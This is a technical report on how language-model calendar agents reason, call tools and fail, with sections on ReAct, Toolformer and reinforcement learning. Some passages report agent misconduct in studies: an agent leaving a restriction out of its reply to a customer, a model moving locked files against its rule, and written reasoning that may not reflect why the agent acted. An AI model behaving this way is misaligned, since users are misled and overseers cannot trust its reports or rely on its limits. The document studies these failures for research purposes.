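# How language model agents that use tools schedule meetings and change calendars, and how they fail

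## What a calendar agent does and what it is built from

A calendar agent is a program that uses a language model to read and change people's calendars in response to requests in ordinary language. A user types, for example, "find half an hour with the design team on Thursday", and the agent looks up who is free, picks a time, creates the meeting and invites the others. Calendar software needs exact entries, such as a date, a start time, an end time and a list of addresses. The language model has to work these out from a loosely worded request.

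How much a weakness in a calendar agent matters depends largely on whether its effects reach people other than the user. If the agent looks up the wrong day, the user gets a wrong answer, which they may notice and can ignore. But moving the wrong meeting changes other people's calendars, and some of them may rearrange their day around it before anyone finds the mistake.

### The model, the loop and the tools

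A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program picks one token, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers train the model on very large collections of text, then on examples of requests with good responses, until its continuations are useful as answers. The model still outputs only text, so a calendar doesn't change until another program acts on that text.

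The model chooses each step from its context, which is all the text it receives at that point. For a calendar agent, the context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and a record of the run so far. The model has no clock, so if the program doesn't put today's date and the user's time zone into the context, the model has no reference date for "next week" and may supply a wrong date that looks as definite as a correct one.

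A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run, such as "find free time" or "create event". A tool call is a request by the model, in a fixed format, to run a named function with given arguments. In simplified form one might look like this:

`search_events(query="Sam", from="2026-10-20", to="2026-10-21")`

The program recognises the format, runs the search against the calendar service and pastes the result, called the observation, into the context. The observation may contain one matching event, several, or an error message. The model then continues from the longer context, either with another tool call or with a reply to the user.

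This cycle is called the agent loop, and in this report an agent is a language model running inside it. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its reasoning, tool calls and observations in order. The design draws on ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer, a 2023 method for training a model to make tool calls.

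Much of an agent's behaviour therefore depends on parts outside the model. Two products can run the same model and differ greatly in how safely they handle a calendar, because their developers chose different tools, put different details into the observations, or made the program pause at different points before running a call.

### Read calls and write calls

A read call fetches information and changes nothing. A write call, which research papers also call a "mutating action", changes an outside system. Anthropic's *Google Calendar*, the directory entry for the connection between the company's Claude assistant and Google's calendar, lists nine tools. Five of them read: `list_calendars`, `list_events`, `search_events`, `get_event` and `suggest_time`. The other four write: `create_event`, `update_event`, `delete_event` and `respond_to_event`. `respond_to_event` is a write call even though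 accepting an invitation doesn't add or move a meeting, because it changes the reply that the organiser sees. The organiser may book a room or cancel the meeting based on that reply.

An agent can safely repeat a failed search any number of times. But if it repeats a `create_event` call because the first response was lost, it may create a second meeting and send a second invitation.

Read calls also carry some risk, though any harm usually comes later. A search that returns the wrong event does no harm until the agent passes that event to `update_event`. Other people write much of what an agent reads on a calendar, including the titles and descriptions of meetings they organise, so a read call can bring a stranger's text into the context.

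### How a calendar stores a meeting

The basic record is the event, which has a title, a start, an end and usually a time zone, along with optional details such as a place and a description. The calendar service gives each event an identifier, a string of characters that distinguishes it from all other events, even those with the same title. One person may have several calendars, such as a private one and one shared with a team, so an agent can put an event on the wrong one. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, the company's Gemini assistant puts a new event on the user's default calendar unless the user names another.

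The organiser of a meeting is the person whose calendar holds the governing version of the event, and the attendees are the people on its guest list. An invitation is a message that adds the event to an attendee's calendar and requests a reply, typically yes, no or maybe. When the organiser changes the time, the calendar service updates the attendees' calendars, with or without emailing them. An attendee who wants a different time can normally only decline the invitation or propose a new time.

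These replies convey less than a person might read into them. Microsoft's Copilot assistant can move one-to-one meetings when a conflict arises. It stops managing a meeting once the other person declines because, according to Microsoft's support page, it cannot tell whether the decline means "cancel this" or "find another time".

Software can find a time that suits several people by comparing their free/busy data, which show when each person is busy but not why. Dana's agent might see that Sam is busy from three to four, but not that Sam is at the dentist. Features that make these comparisons are now common. Android Authority's *Gemini in Google Calendar is getting so good at scheduling meetings* (2026) describes one that checks attendees' calendars and working hours, proposes times that work for all of them, and suggests a new time if several people decline. The data depend on how people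 label their events, though. Copilot's rescheduling feature counts an event as a conflict only if its status is "Busy" or "Out of office", so it won't reschedule a meeting because of a tentative appointment, even one that the person intends to keep.

A repeating series is a meeting that recurs on a pattern. Calendar software generally stores a weekly call as one event with a recurrence rule, a short piece of text that amounts to "every Tuesday", and works out the individual dates, or occurrences, from that rule. A user can move a single occurrence, which creates an exception to the rule, or edit the series, which changes every occurrence the rule generates. In most calendar programs the user chooses between these in a dialogue box, whereas an agent has to specify the choice in its tool call.

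### Dana's request

This report uses one example throughout. Dana works in New York and organises a recurring call with Sam, who lives in London. The call takes place every Tuesday at 9:00 in New York and 14:00 in London. On Monday 19 October 2026, Dana tells the agent, "Move my Tuesday call with Sam to next week, same time, and let him know."

Dana's request leaves several things undecided, and the agent must settle each one, deliberately or by default, before it can write anything to the calendar. A human assistant who had worked with Dana for a year might settle them without thinking about them.

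- Which Sam? Dana's contacts may include more than one, and a search for "Sam" may also return Samantha or Samir. "Him" rules out some of them, if the agent has any way to know.
- One occurrence or the series? "My Tuesday call" could mean tomorrow's call or the standing arrangement. If the agent moves tomorrow's call by exactly a week, it lands on top of the call that the series already places on 27 October. Dana may have forgotten that, or may just want to skip a week.
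- Whose "same time"? British clocks go back on Sunday 25 October 2026 and American clocks a week later. On Tuesday 27 October, 9:00 in New York is therefore 13:00 in London, and the call can keep its usual hour for Dana or for Sam but not for both.
- What does Sam hear, and from whom? The calendar's automatic update may be enough to "let him know", or Dana may expect a personal message. A message needs wording, perhaps a reason, and a decision about whether it goes out before the change or after it.

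Dana also does not say whether Sam is free at the new time, but writes as if the move were settled. The agent could check Sam's free/busy data, ask Sam, or assume Dana is right.

### What assistants could do in late 2026

By late 2026 the main assistants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could all write to calendars. According to Google's undated help page, Gemini can create, reschedule and cancel events, but cannot invite people or edit the location of an existing event. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) describes an agent that schedules meetings, adds attendees, moves events and declines invitations with a note to the organiser. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* says ChatGPT can check availability and create events in Google Calendar. Since October it can also update events in Apple's iCloud Calendar (Campbell, 2026, *ChatGPT can work with your iCloud Mail and Calendar*),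 and the rollout includes the free plan (Mangalam, 2026, *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins*). Claude perhaps has the fullest list of calendar functions. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* covers creating, updating and deleting events, managing attendee lists, answering invitations and setting up recurring meetings.

They differ more in when they ask for approval. Copilot Cowork asks the user to approve each action beforehand, as does Claude by default. In Claude's Auto mode, actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. ChatGPT has a setting for this, with four possible levels listed by OpenAI, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". One of them, "Allow read actions", matches the division between read and write calls, so ChatGPT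 reads without asking but asks before it changes anything. Google says that Gemini shows an Undo button after a change, but that undoing the change does not recall an email already sent to guests. Some features act on permission given in advance. According to Google's *Gemini can now help you schedule time with others in Gmail*, Gemini puts suggested times into the user's reply, and once the other person picks one, an invitation is automatically added to everyone's calendar. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) explains that Copilot can accept or decline invitations under standing instructions, such as always accepting meetings from a manager when the user is free. Once a user has switched on automatic rescheduling for a one-to-one meeting, Copilot moves it without asking again, and the other person gets an ordinary update that doesn't show that software made the change.

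### From request to changed calendar

Products differ in detail, but Dana's request would take roughly this path through most of them.

1. The program assembles the context from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the date, Dana's time zone and Dana's sentence.
2. The model produces a read call that searches Tuesday's events for Sam. The program runs it, and the observation brings back a matching event with its identifier, its attendees and the fact that it belongs to a series.
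3. The model may make further read calls, for example to see what next Tuesday looks like or when Sam is busy. Up to this point Dana could abandon the request and no calendar would be any different.
4. The model produces a write call. It contains one identifier, which stands for either the occurrence or the series, and one start time in one time zone. Whatever Dana left open now has a definite value, whether or not the model's written reasoning ever mentioned the choice.
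5. The program checks that the call has the right format. Depending on the product and its settings, it then shows Dana the proposed change or sends the call straight to the calendar service.
6. The service checks that Dana's account may edit the event, stores the new time and updates Sam's calendar. It may also email Sam, depending on the options in the call.
7. The service's response returns to the model as an observation. The model may then call an email tool to write to Sam, and it finishes by telling Dana that the call has moved.

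The response in the last step confirms that the service stored the values it received. If the agent had picked the wrong Sam in step 2, the response would look the same, and so would the message to Dana, unless it gave Sam's full name.

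## ReAct: alternating written reasoning with actions

After finding Dana's call and before moving it, the model can write text that isn't a tool call, such as a note that the call belongs to a series. It can also move the call without writing anything first. ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", made such notes a regular part of the agent loop.

Before 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with arithmetic and multi-step questions, but the model can't look anything up along the way. Other systems let a model issue commands to a browser or a robot without writing down its reasoning. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put written reasoning and actions into a single stream of text.

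### The formal idea

At each time step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. It follows a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which assigns a probability to each action given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). In a language model agent, the model is the policy. For a calendar agent, the set A contains calls such as `search_events` and `update_event`.

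Choosing the right action often takes several steps of inference from the context. To work out that moving the call would create a clash, the agent has to combine the event's date, its recurrence rule and the words "next week", because no field in Dana's calendar records the clash. A policy that can only act has to choose the right action without writing out these steps.

ReAct enlarges the action set from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L is called a thought. When the model produces a thought âₜ, the program runs nothing and returns no observation, so the thought can't move a meeting. The program only adds the thought to the context, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). The model chooses its next action from this longer context, so the thought can affect which call it makes next.

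Since L has no limit, an agent that had to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful would need a great deal of training. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using a model that had already learned from a very large body of text, Google's PaLM-540B. They left its weights alone and put between one and six worked examples into the prompt, in which a person had typed thoughts next to the actions. For question answering, the loop runs like this:

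```
context = instructions + worked examples + request
repeat at most N times:
    thought = model(context)              # changes only the context
    action  = model(context + thought)
    if action is finish(answer):
        return answer
    observation = run(action)             # may change the outside world
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return "no answer"
```

Yao and colleagues set the step limit to 7 for one set of questions and 5 for another, because more steps brought no improvement. For tasks with long chains of actions, they let the model decide when to write a thought.

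Developers still build agents this way. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves other agents' prompts using the same cycle of thinking, acting and observing. One of the paper's test tasks is calendar scheduling with conflict detection.

### Dana's request as a trace

Here is one way the loop could handle "Move my Tuesday call with Sam to next week, same time, and let him know."

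| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today is Monday 19 October, so Tuesday is tomorrow. I need the call with Sam. | `search_events(query="Sam", from="2026-10-20", to="2026-10-21")` | "Dana / Sam", 9:00 New York time, event `call-1020`, part of a weekly series |
| 2 | The call repeats every week, so there may already be one on 27 October. | `list_events(from="2026-10-27", to="2026-10-28")` | "Dana / Sam", 9:00 New York time, event `call-1027` |
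| 3 | Moving tomorrow's call would put it on top of this one. Dana may want to skip a week. I should ask. | `finish("You already have a call with Sam next Tuesday at 9:00. Should I cancel tomorrow's?")` | None, because the loop has ended |

If the second thought had been "Dana wants this a week later at 9:00", the most likely next action would have been `update_event` on `call-1020`, and the calendar service would have accepted it. That one sentence would have caused the different outcome, since the model, tools and calendar are the same in both runs. The trace also contains no thought about the British clock change, so if Dana had confirmed a move, the agent would probably have kept 9:00 in New York without considering what time that would be for Sam.

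### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and in two simulated environments. Answering a HotpotQA question requires two or more Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to tell. For both sets, the model could retrieve the opening sentences of a Wikipedia page, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish.

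On HotpotQA, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than chain-of-thought reasoning alone (29.4%). On FEVER it did better, with 60.9% against 56.3%, probably because true and false claims may differ in one small detail that the model has to look up. Actions without thoughts scored lower than ReAct on both datasets. The best HotpotQA result without dataset-specific training, 35.1%, came from running ReAct and, if it ran out of steps, taking a majority vote among 21 chains of thought. Systems trained specifically for these datasets scored much higher, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

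ReAct gained more on tasks that required long sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a pan, cleaning it and putting it on a table. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games, and it averaged 57% across all six. BUTLER, a baseline trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37% in the best of eight runs. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct chose a fully suitable product in 40.0% of cases, about 10 points more than the trained baselines, while human experts did so in 59.6%.

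The model couldn't do any harm in these tests. It couldn't edit Wikipedia, and its purchases on WebShop weren't real. Yao and colleagues chose the environments partly for that reason, and warned that connecting a language model to real environments could lead it to look up private information or take harmful actions.

### Fewer invented facts, more faulty steps

To see how the two methods failed on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method. They sorted the runs with wrong answers as follows:

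| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Hallucination (invented reasoning or facts) | 0% | 56% |
| Answer right but worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

These are shares of the failures, and both methods failed about equally often, so comparing the columns is fair. The zero comes from only 50 runs, and ReAct does sometimes invent things. Of its right answers, 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone. In one ALFWorld game, the model failed the task because it had written a false thought about the state of the house.

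Hallucination fell because a search puts the relevant sentence into the context, where the model can copy it. When a model reasons without tools, every fact has to come from what it learned in training, and later steps build on any fact it gets wrong.

Each step in ReAct also depends on the results of earlier actions. If a search returns nothing useful, the context gains a thought, a call and an empty result, but the model is no closer to solving the problem. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so two identical attempts make a third more likely. PaLM also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so no random variation could break the pattern. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding caused the loops. They attributed the other reasoning errors to the fixed order of thought, action and observation, which gave the model less freedom to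 arrange its reasoning.

Newer models still lose some accuracy to the format used for calling tools. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated the accuracy gained by running a tool from the accuracy lost to the format. When a question contained distracting text on a related subject, the format often lowered accuracy by more than the tools raised it.

### Repeated-step loops

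Agents still get stuck in loops despite better decoding. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reviews earlier work on looping, reports that newer models are less prone to plain repetition but that reasoning models can loop in other ways, such as by avoiding a correct action that is harder to carry out. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, weaker models often called similar tools repeatedly without learning anything new, and agents escaped such loops only 35.7% of the time.

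*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers some support for the idea that unchanging observations keep a loop going. Its agent, which chose which joint of a mechanical device to move, looped less when its observations were noisy. Looping and success were negatively correlated (−0.69), although an agent may loop because it is already failing.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. It found that loops persisted even when the program gave the model summaries designed to preserve its past actions, so it trains the model, using cases in which the agent later broke out of a loop as examples of the better move. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts the third and later times that an agent takes the same action in the same state. Successful runs also contained such repeats, so the method treats them as a cue to bring in help rather than marking the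 run as failed. For example, Dana may want the agent to check several times whether Sam has replied.

The definition of a loop in *DeLoop* works well for read calls but would miss the repetition that does most harm on a calendar. Each time an agent repeats `create_event`, the service returns a new event with a new identifier, so a detector that looks for identical observations would not flag the loop, even as duplicate invitations go out.

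The last safeguard is the stopping rule, and some programs lack one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and found 68 loops without a firm limit in 47 of them. In one project, a planner kept asking the model for a plan until the program could parse the reply. A step limit doesn't undo actions already taken, and a calendar agent limited to 20 steps can still send many duplicate invitations.

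### The critique of ReAct prompting

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that ReAct's gains on ALFWorld came from the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test task. The results had seemed to show that thoughts helped the model plan. In the original set-up, both examples were of the same task type as the test, so an agent that had to heat an object and put it away saw two complete solutions to other heat-and-put-away tasks.

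Their design changed only the examples and left the test games alone. Some versions moved all the thoughts to the beginning, as a general plan. Others replaced the useful thoughts with a placebo along the lines of "take a deep breath and work step by step". A third group made the examples less like the test, by swapping object names for synonyms or by taking the examples from another type of task. The published version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added WebShop and a baseline with no thoughts at all. These are its success rates on ALFWorld, in per cent:

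| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts moved to the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The most convincing results are in the last column, where all four models' scores collapsed when the examples came from another task, even though tasks in the game share up to 80% of their actions. Smaller changes could also lower scores sharply. Replacing 36 names in the examples with synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%. But the version with all its thoughts at the start also did worse when both examples came from another task, falling from 46.6% to 10.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The dependence on similar examples therefore seems to come from teaching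 a model by example, whether or not thoughts alternate with actions.

The effect of the thoughts varied by model. GPT-4 did far better without any thoughts, while Claude Opus's successes fell by almost half when placebos replaced the real ones. Bhambri and colleagues ran only 60 games per setting for these two models, so small differences between columns mean little, but these two gaps are large. The WebShop results are less informative because no model reached 10% with any prompt.

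ALFWorld also suits planning in advance, as Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge, because the house changes only when the agent acts. A calendar agent can't know before its first search that Dana's call repeats, and Sam may accept another meeting while the agent is working.

The critique also applies to agents that learn ReAct from worked examples in a prompt, an approach that has since become less common. Yao and colleagues had already found that, for smaller models, prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After training on just 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 540-billion-parameter one. Developers now commonly train models to alternate reasoning with tool calls, so a calendar agent needs no worked example of a rescheduled meeting in its prompt. Performance may still depend on how closely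 a task resembles the training data. When Dumitrescu and colleagues removed the tools their agent used to study its own failures, it stayed competitive on public benchmarks but fell well behind on specialised company tasks. They suspect that the model already knew the public benchmarks from training.

### Reasoning between calls in current models

ReAct combined writing new thoughts with keeping old ones in the context, and newer experiments can separate the two. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system to do this. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages told it that a file's lock had changed but didn't give the new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. A calendar agent is in a similar position when it checks who is free and then learns that a meeting has changed.

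Without reasoning, the open model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each action, the rate fell to about 2%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. Keeping the earlier reasoning made almost no further difference in these short runs, but in runs twice as long it cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Relying on old notes could also cause errors. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. A calendar agent could make a similar mistake by relying on a note that Sam is free at 9:00, written before Sam accepted something else for that time.

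Developers of larger agents report much bigger benefits from keeping old reasoning. MiniMax (2025) found that its M2 model scored 87 on the customer-service benchmark Tau² when the program kept earlier thoughts and 64 when it deleted them. On a test of web research, the scores were 44.0 and 31.4. *DeepTool* (2026) found an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks. These results don't really contradict those of Mouseli and Moayedi, whose runs were short and kept the full history in the context, so the agent could always work out the state again. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that M2 was designed to carry its reasoning forward, so deleting that reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't built for.

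More thinking does not always help an agent that talks to a user. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made five models write a private thought before every step in simulated shop, airline and phone tasks. Success on a single attempt fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task. GPT-4.1's chance of completing the same shop task in both of two attempts fell from 63.5% to 52.5%, although on airline tasks it rose from 31.3% to 40.7%.

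One of their examples suggests why. A customer wanted to cancel a single item, but the system could cancel only whole orders. The agent without the extra thought explained this, and the customer kept the order. The agent with the extra thought wrote a private note about the request, left the restriction out of its reply and asked the customer to confirm. Li and colleagues reversed much of the loss by instructing the agent to tell users what they need to know. A calendar agent could fail the same way by noting privately that next Tuesday already has a call and then asking Dana only, "Shall I go ahead?"

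Agents can also reason about a fact instead of checking it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that reasoning helped its agents plan searches and keep track of constraints, but that they sometimes reasoned their way to an answer they should have looked up. The best-supported use of a thought is therefore to work out the current state from fresh observations just before a call, especially a write call.

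### Whether the reasoning shows why the agent acted

Yao and colleagues proposed that people could read an agent's written thoughts to inspect the basis of its decisions. If that is right, Dana could read the trace before approving a change. But a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its choice. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites studies in which changing a model's written reasoning had only a limited effect on its answers, which suggests that the reasoning was a justification after the fact.

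The direct test is to alter a thought and see whether the action changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents by replacing one thought with a contradictory one, rerunning the agent from that point and comparing the results. Yao and colleagues had done something similar by hand in one failed ALFWorld game, where editing two thoughts was enough for the agent to succeed.

Mouseli and Moayedi carried out such swaps on a larger scale. They took 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave Qwen3-8B the reasoning it had written for the other version. The model never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 cases when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, even though its context showed that the file was locked. The reasoning was clearly steering the action in this setting. The effect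 was less general than this result suggests, because once a later event had changed the lock, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

They also edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked. The move changed in just one pair. The model seemed to follow the plan in its reasoning rather than the fact given to justify it. An agent that writes "Sam is free at 9:00, so I will move the call" might therefore still have moved the call if it had written that Sam was busy. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the model's internals and reach a compatible conclusion, that a match between the concepts in the written reasoning and those behind the answer doesn't show that the shared concepts produced the answer.

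## Toolformer and training models to call tools

Training a model to call tools, instead of putting worked examples in its prompt, requires many texts with tool calls in sensible places. Earlier projects relied on people to supply much of this material. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model write the calls itself. They ran all the calls with a program, then trained the model on those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

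Toolformer trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The calendar took no input and returned only today's date, as in "Today is Monday, January 30, 2023." It held no events and couldn't book anything. The other four tools also only returned information, so every call in Toolformer was a read call.

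### How Toolformer makes its training data

The method starts from a large collection of ordinary web pages. For each text and each tool, it goes through these steps:

1. Choose positions. A prompt with a few handwritten examples asks the model to add calls to the text. At each position i, the model assigns a probability to starting a call there. The program keeps positions where this probability exceeds a threshold τₛ, by default 5%, up to a maximum of five.
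2. Write candidates. The model writes up to five calls for each position.
3. Run the calls. The program executes every candidate and saves each result as text.
4. Filter. The program keeps a call only if the call and its result make the next words sufficiently easier to predict.
5. Fine-tune. The program inserts the surviving calls and results into the original texts, and the model trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction.

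After training, the model writes text as usual until it produces the arrow that separates a call from its result. The program then pauses the model, runs the call, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

The filter in step 4 compares losses. A loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. For a call at position i in a text x₁ … xₙ, with some extra text z placed in front, the loss is:

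```
L(z) = − Σ w(j−i) · log p(xj | z, x1 … xj−1),   summed over j = i … n
```

The weights w make nearby tokens count most. They fall in the ratio 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then stay at 0, so only the first five tokens after the call matter. Dividing by 3 makes them add up to 1. The program then computes two quantities:

```
L⁺ = L(call with its result)
L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)
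```

Toolformer keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f, where τ_f is normally 1.0. L⁻ includes the call without its result because the wording of a call can itself hint at the text that follows. For example, a calendar call suggests that a date is coming.

### One filter decision with numbers

One web page in the training data listed a place as "open on Friday, March 10, and Sunday, March 19". The model proposed a calendar call after "Friday," and the tool returned "Today is Thursday, March 9, 2017." The coming Friday must then be March 10, so the result makes the next two tokens much easier to predict. Schick and colleagues report a score of 2.11 for this call. The probabilities below are illustrative and give the same score.

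| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.333 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| , | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| and | 0.133 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sunday | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss | | 2.90 | 2.81 | 0.70 |

Here L⁻ is 2.81, the smaller of the first two losses, and L⁺ is 0.70. The difference of 2.11 is above 1.0, so the call stays in the training text.

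The filter's scores do not always match how useful a call is. In "Enjoy these pictures from the Easter Egg Hunt", a call that returned a date in April scored only 0.33, too low to pass the usual threshold, although Schick and colleagues judged it useful. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned nothing relevant but scored 0.92. Raising the threshold τ_f from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the number of texts that kept a calendar call from 61,811 to 20,587, and raising it to 2.0 left 3,007.

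The program took the date from each page's web address, not from an actual calendar, and assumed that the author had written the page on that day. It discarded pages without a date in their address, about 82% of the total.

### Results and limits

Schick and colleagues tested the calendar on DATESET, a set of 9,400 questions such as "How many days ago was August 14, 2020?" Toolformer answered 27.3% correctly, compared with 3.9% for the original GPT-J and 0.8% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times as large. It called the calendar for 54.8% of the questions. With calls switched off, its score fell to 5.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from using the tool rather than the extra training.

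On TEMPLAMA, a test about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for, Toolformer scored 16.3% against 13.7% for GPT-J, but it used the calendar for only 0.2% of the questions. The improvement came mostly from the search and question-answering tools. The best approach would have been to get the date first and then ask the question-answering system about that date. Toolformer couldn't do this, because Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input to prevent endless calling. It also had no training examples in which one call used the result of another, because the model had generated the calls for each tool separately.

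Dana's request needs such a chain because `update_event` requires the identifier that the search returns. Toolformer also couldn't refine a search after a poor result.

Toolformer's training also took no account of the downsides of making a call. Under ordinary decoding, the model was somewhat selective on one set of factual questions, calling a tool for 40.3% of them, mostly those it would otherwise have answered badly. To encourage tool use, Schick and colleagues then let it start a call whenever the call marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, but the model now made calls for 98.1% of the questions and was no longer selective. When calls only read data, the extra ones mostly just use more time and computing.

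### Why the method would be unsafe on a live calendar

Toolformer runs every candidate call before it filters any out. With the default settings, it can run 25 calls for one text and one tool. It leaves useless calls out of the training data and has nothing else to undo.

Now suppose the tool is `update_event`, connected to Dana's real calendar, and the training text is an old email containing "I've moved our call to Tuesday". The model might propose moving several different meetings, some to times nobody wanted. The program would make all of these changes, and the calendar service would update the attendees' calendars, before any loss was computed. Removing a bad call from the training text afterwards would not undo the change it made to the calendar.

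Unlike searches, the candidate calls would also interfere with one another. The second call would run on a calendar that the first had already changed, so its result would depend on the order of the calls.

Even if the changes did no harm, the score would be a poor measure of write calls. The loss measures the value of the text a call returns, but a write call is useful mainly for what it changes. A calendar service may return much the same confirmation for a correct update and a wrong one, and neither confirmation does much to help the model predict the next words of an email.

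A simulated calendar removes the danger because a program can copy it, let the model change the copy, and then discard it. Researchers who build simulated systems usually give more practical reasons. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent World Model* that many services have no public interface and that training needs thousands of fast, stable interactions. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes real services as expensive and unstable for training.

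### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

Toolformer scores each tool call by how much it helps the model predict the next few words. Most of the newer methods discussed here use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training adjusts its weights to make behaviour that earns a high numerical reward more likely. The reward usually applies to the whole sequence of steps, so a search can be rewarded for making a later update possible.

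Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give a clear account of the procedure. The model attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt, or run, a reward r. The program then compares each reward with the others in the group:

```
advantage of run i = (ri − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) raises the probability of everything the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. It skips the observations, because the tools produced those. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

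Suppose that a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some programs divide by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

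If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Pu and colleagues calculate that when a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, a group of eight contains both outcomes only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. By using larger groups and keeping the hardest tasks, among other measures, they raised an open 14-billion-parameter model's score by more than 50 points on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The model reached 86.9% on the standard test. Earlier work had dropped the hardest tasks as harmful to training, but these results suggest that the groups had been too small.

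### Building the simulated systems

Developers used to have little suitable data for training models to make tool calls that change data. According to *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), many synthetic training sets focus on read-only tools, so they don't teach a model to work with systems that its own actions change.

*Agent World Model* had a language model write 1,000 simulated services, covering areas such as shopping, travel and finance. The model first listed tasks users might want done. It then designed a database, filled it with sample records, wrote tools that read and change the records, and wrote code to inspect the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar order, except that the tasks come last. Each training step in *Agent World Model* used 64 tasks, each run 16 times, so 1,024 separate copies of the services ran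 at once.

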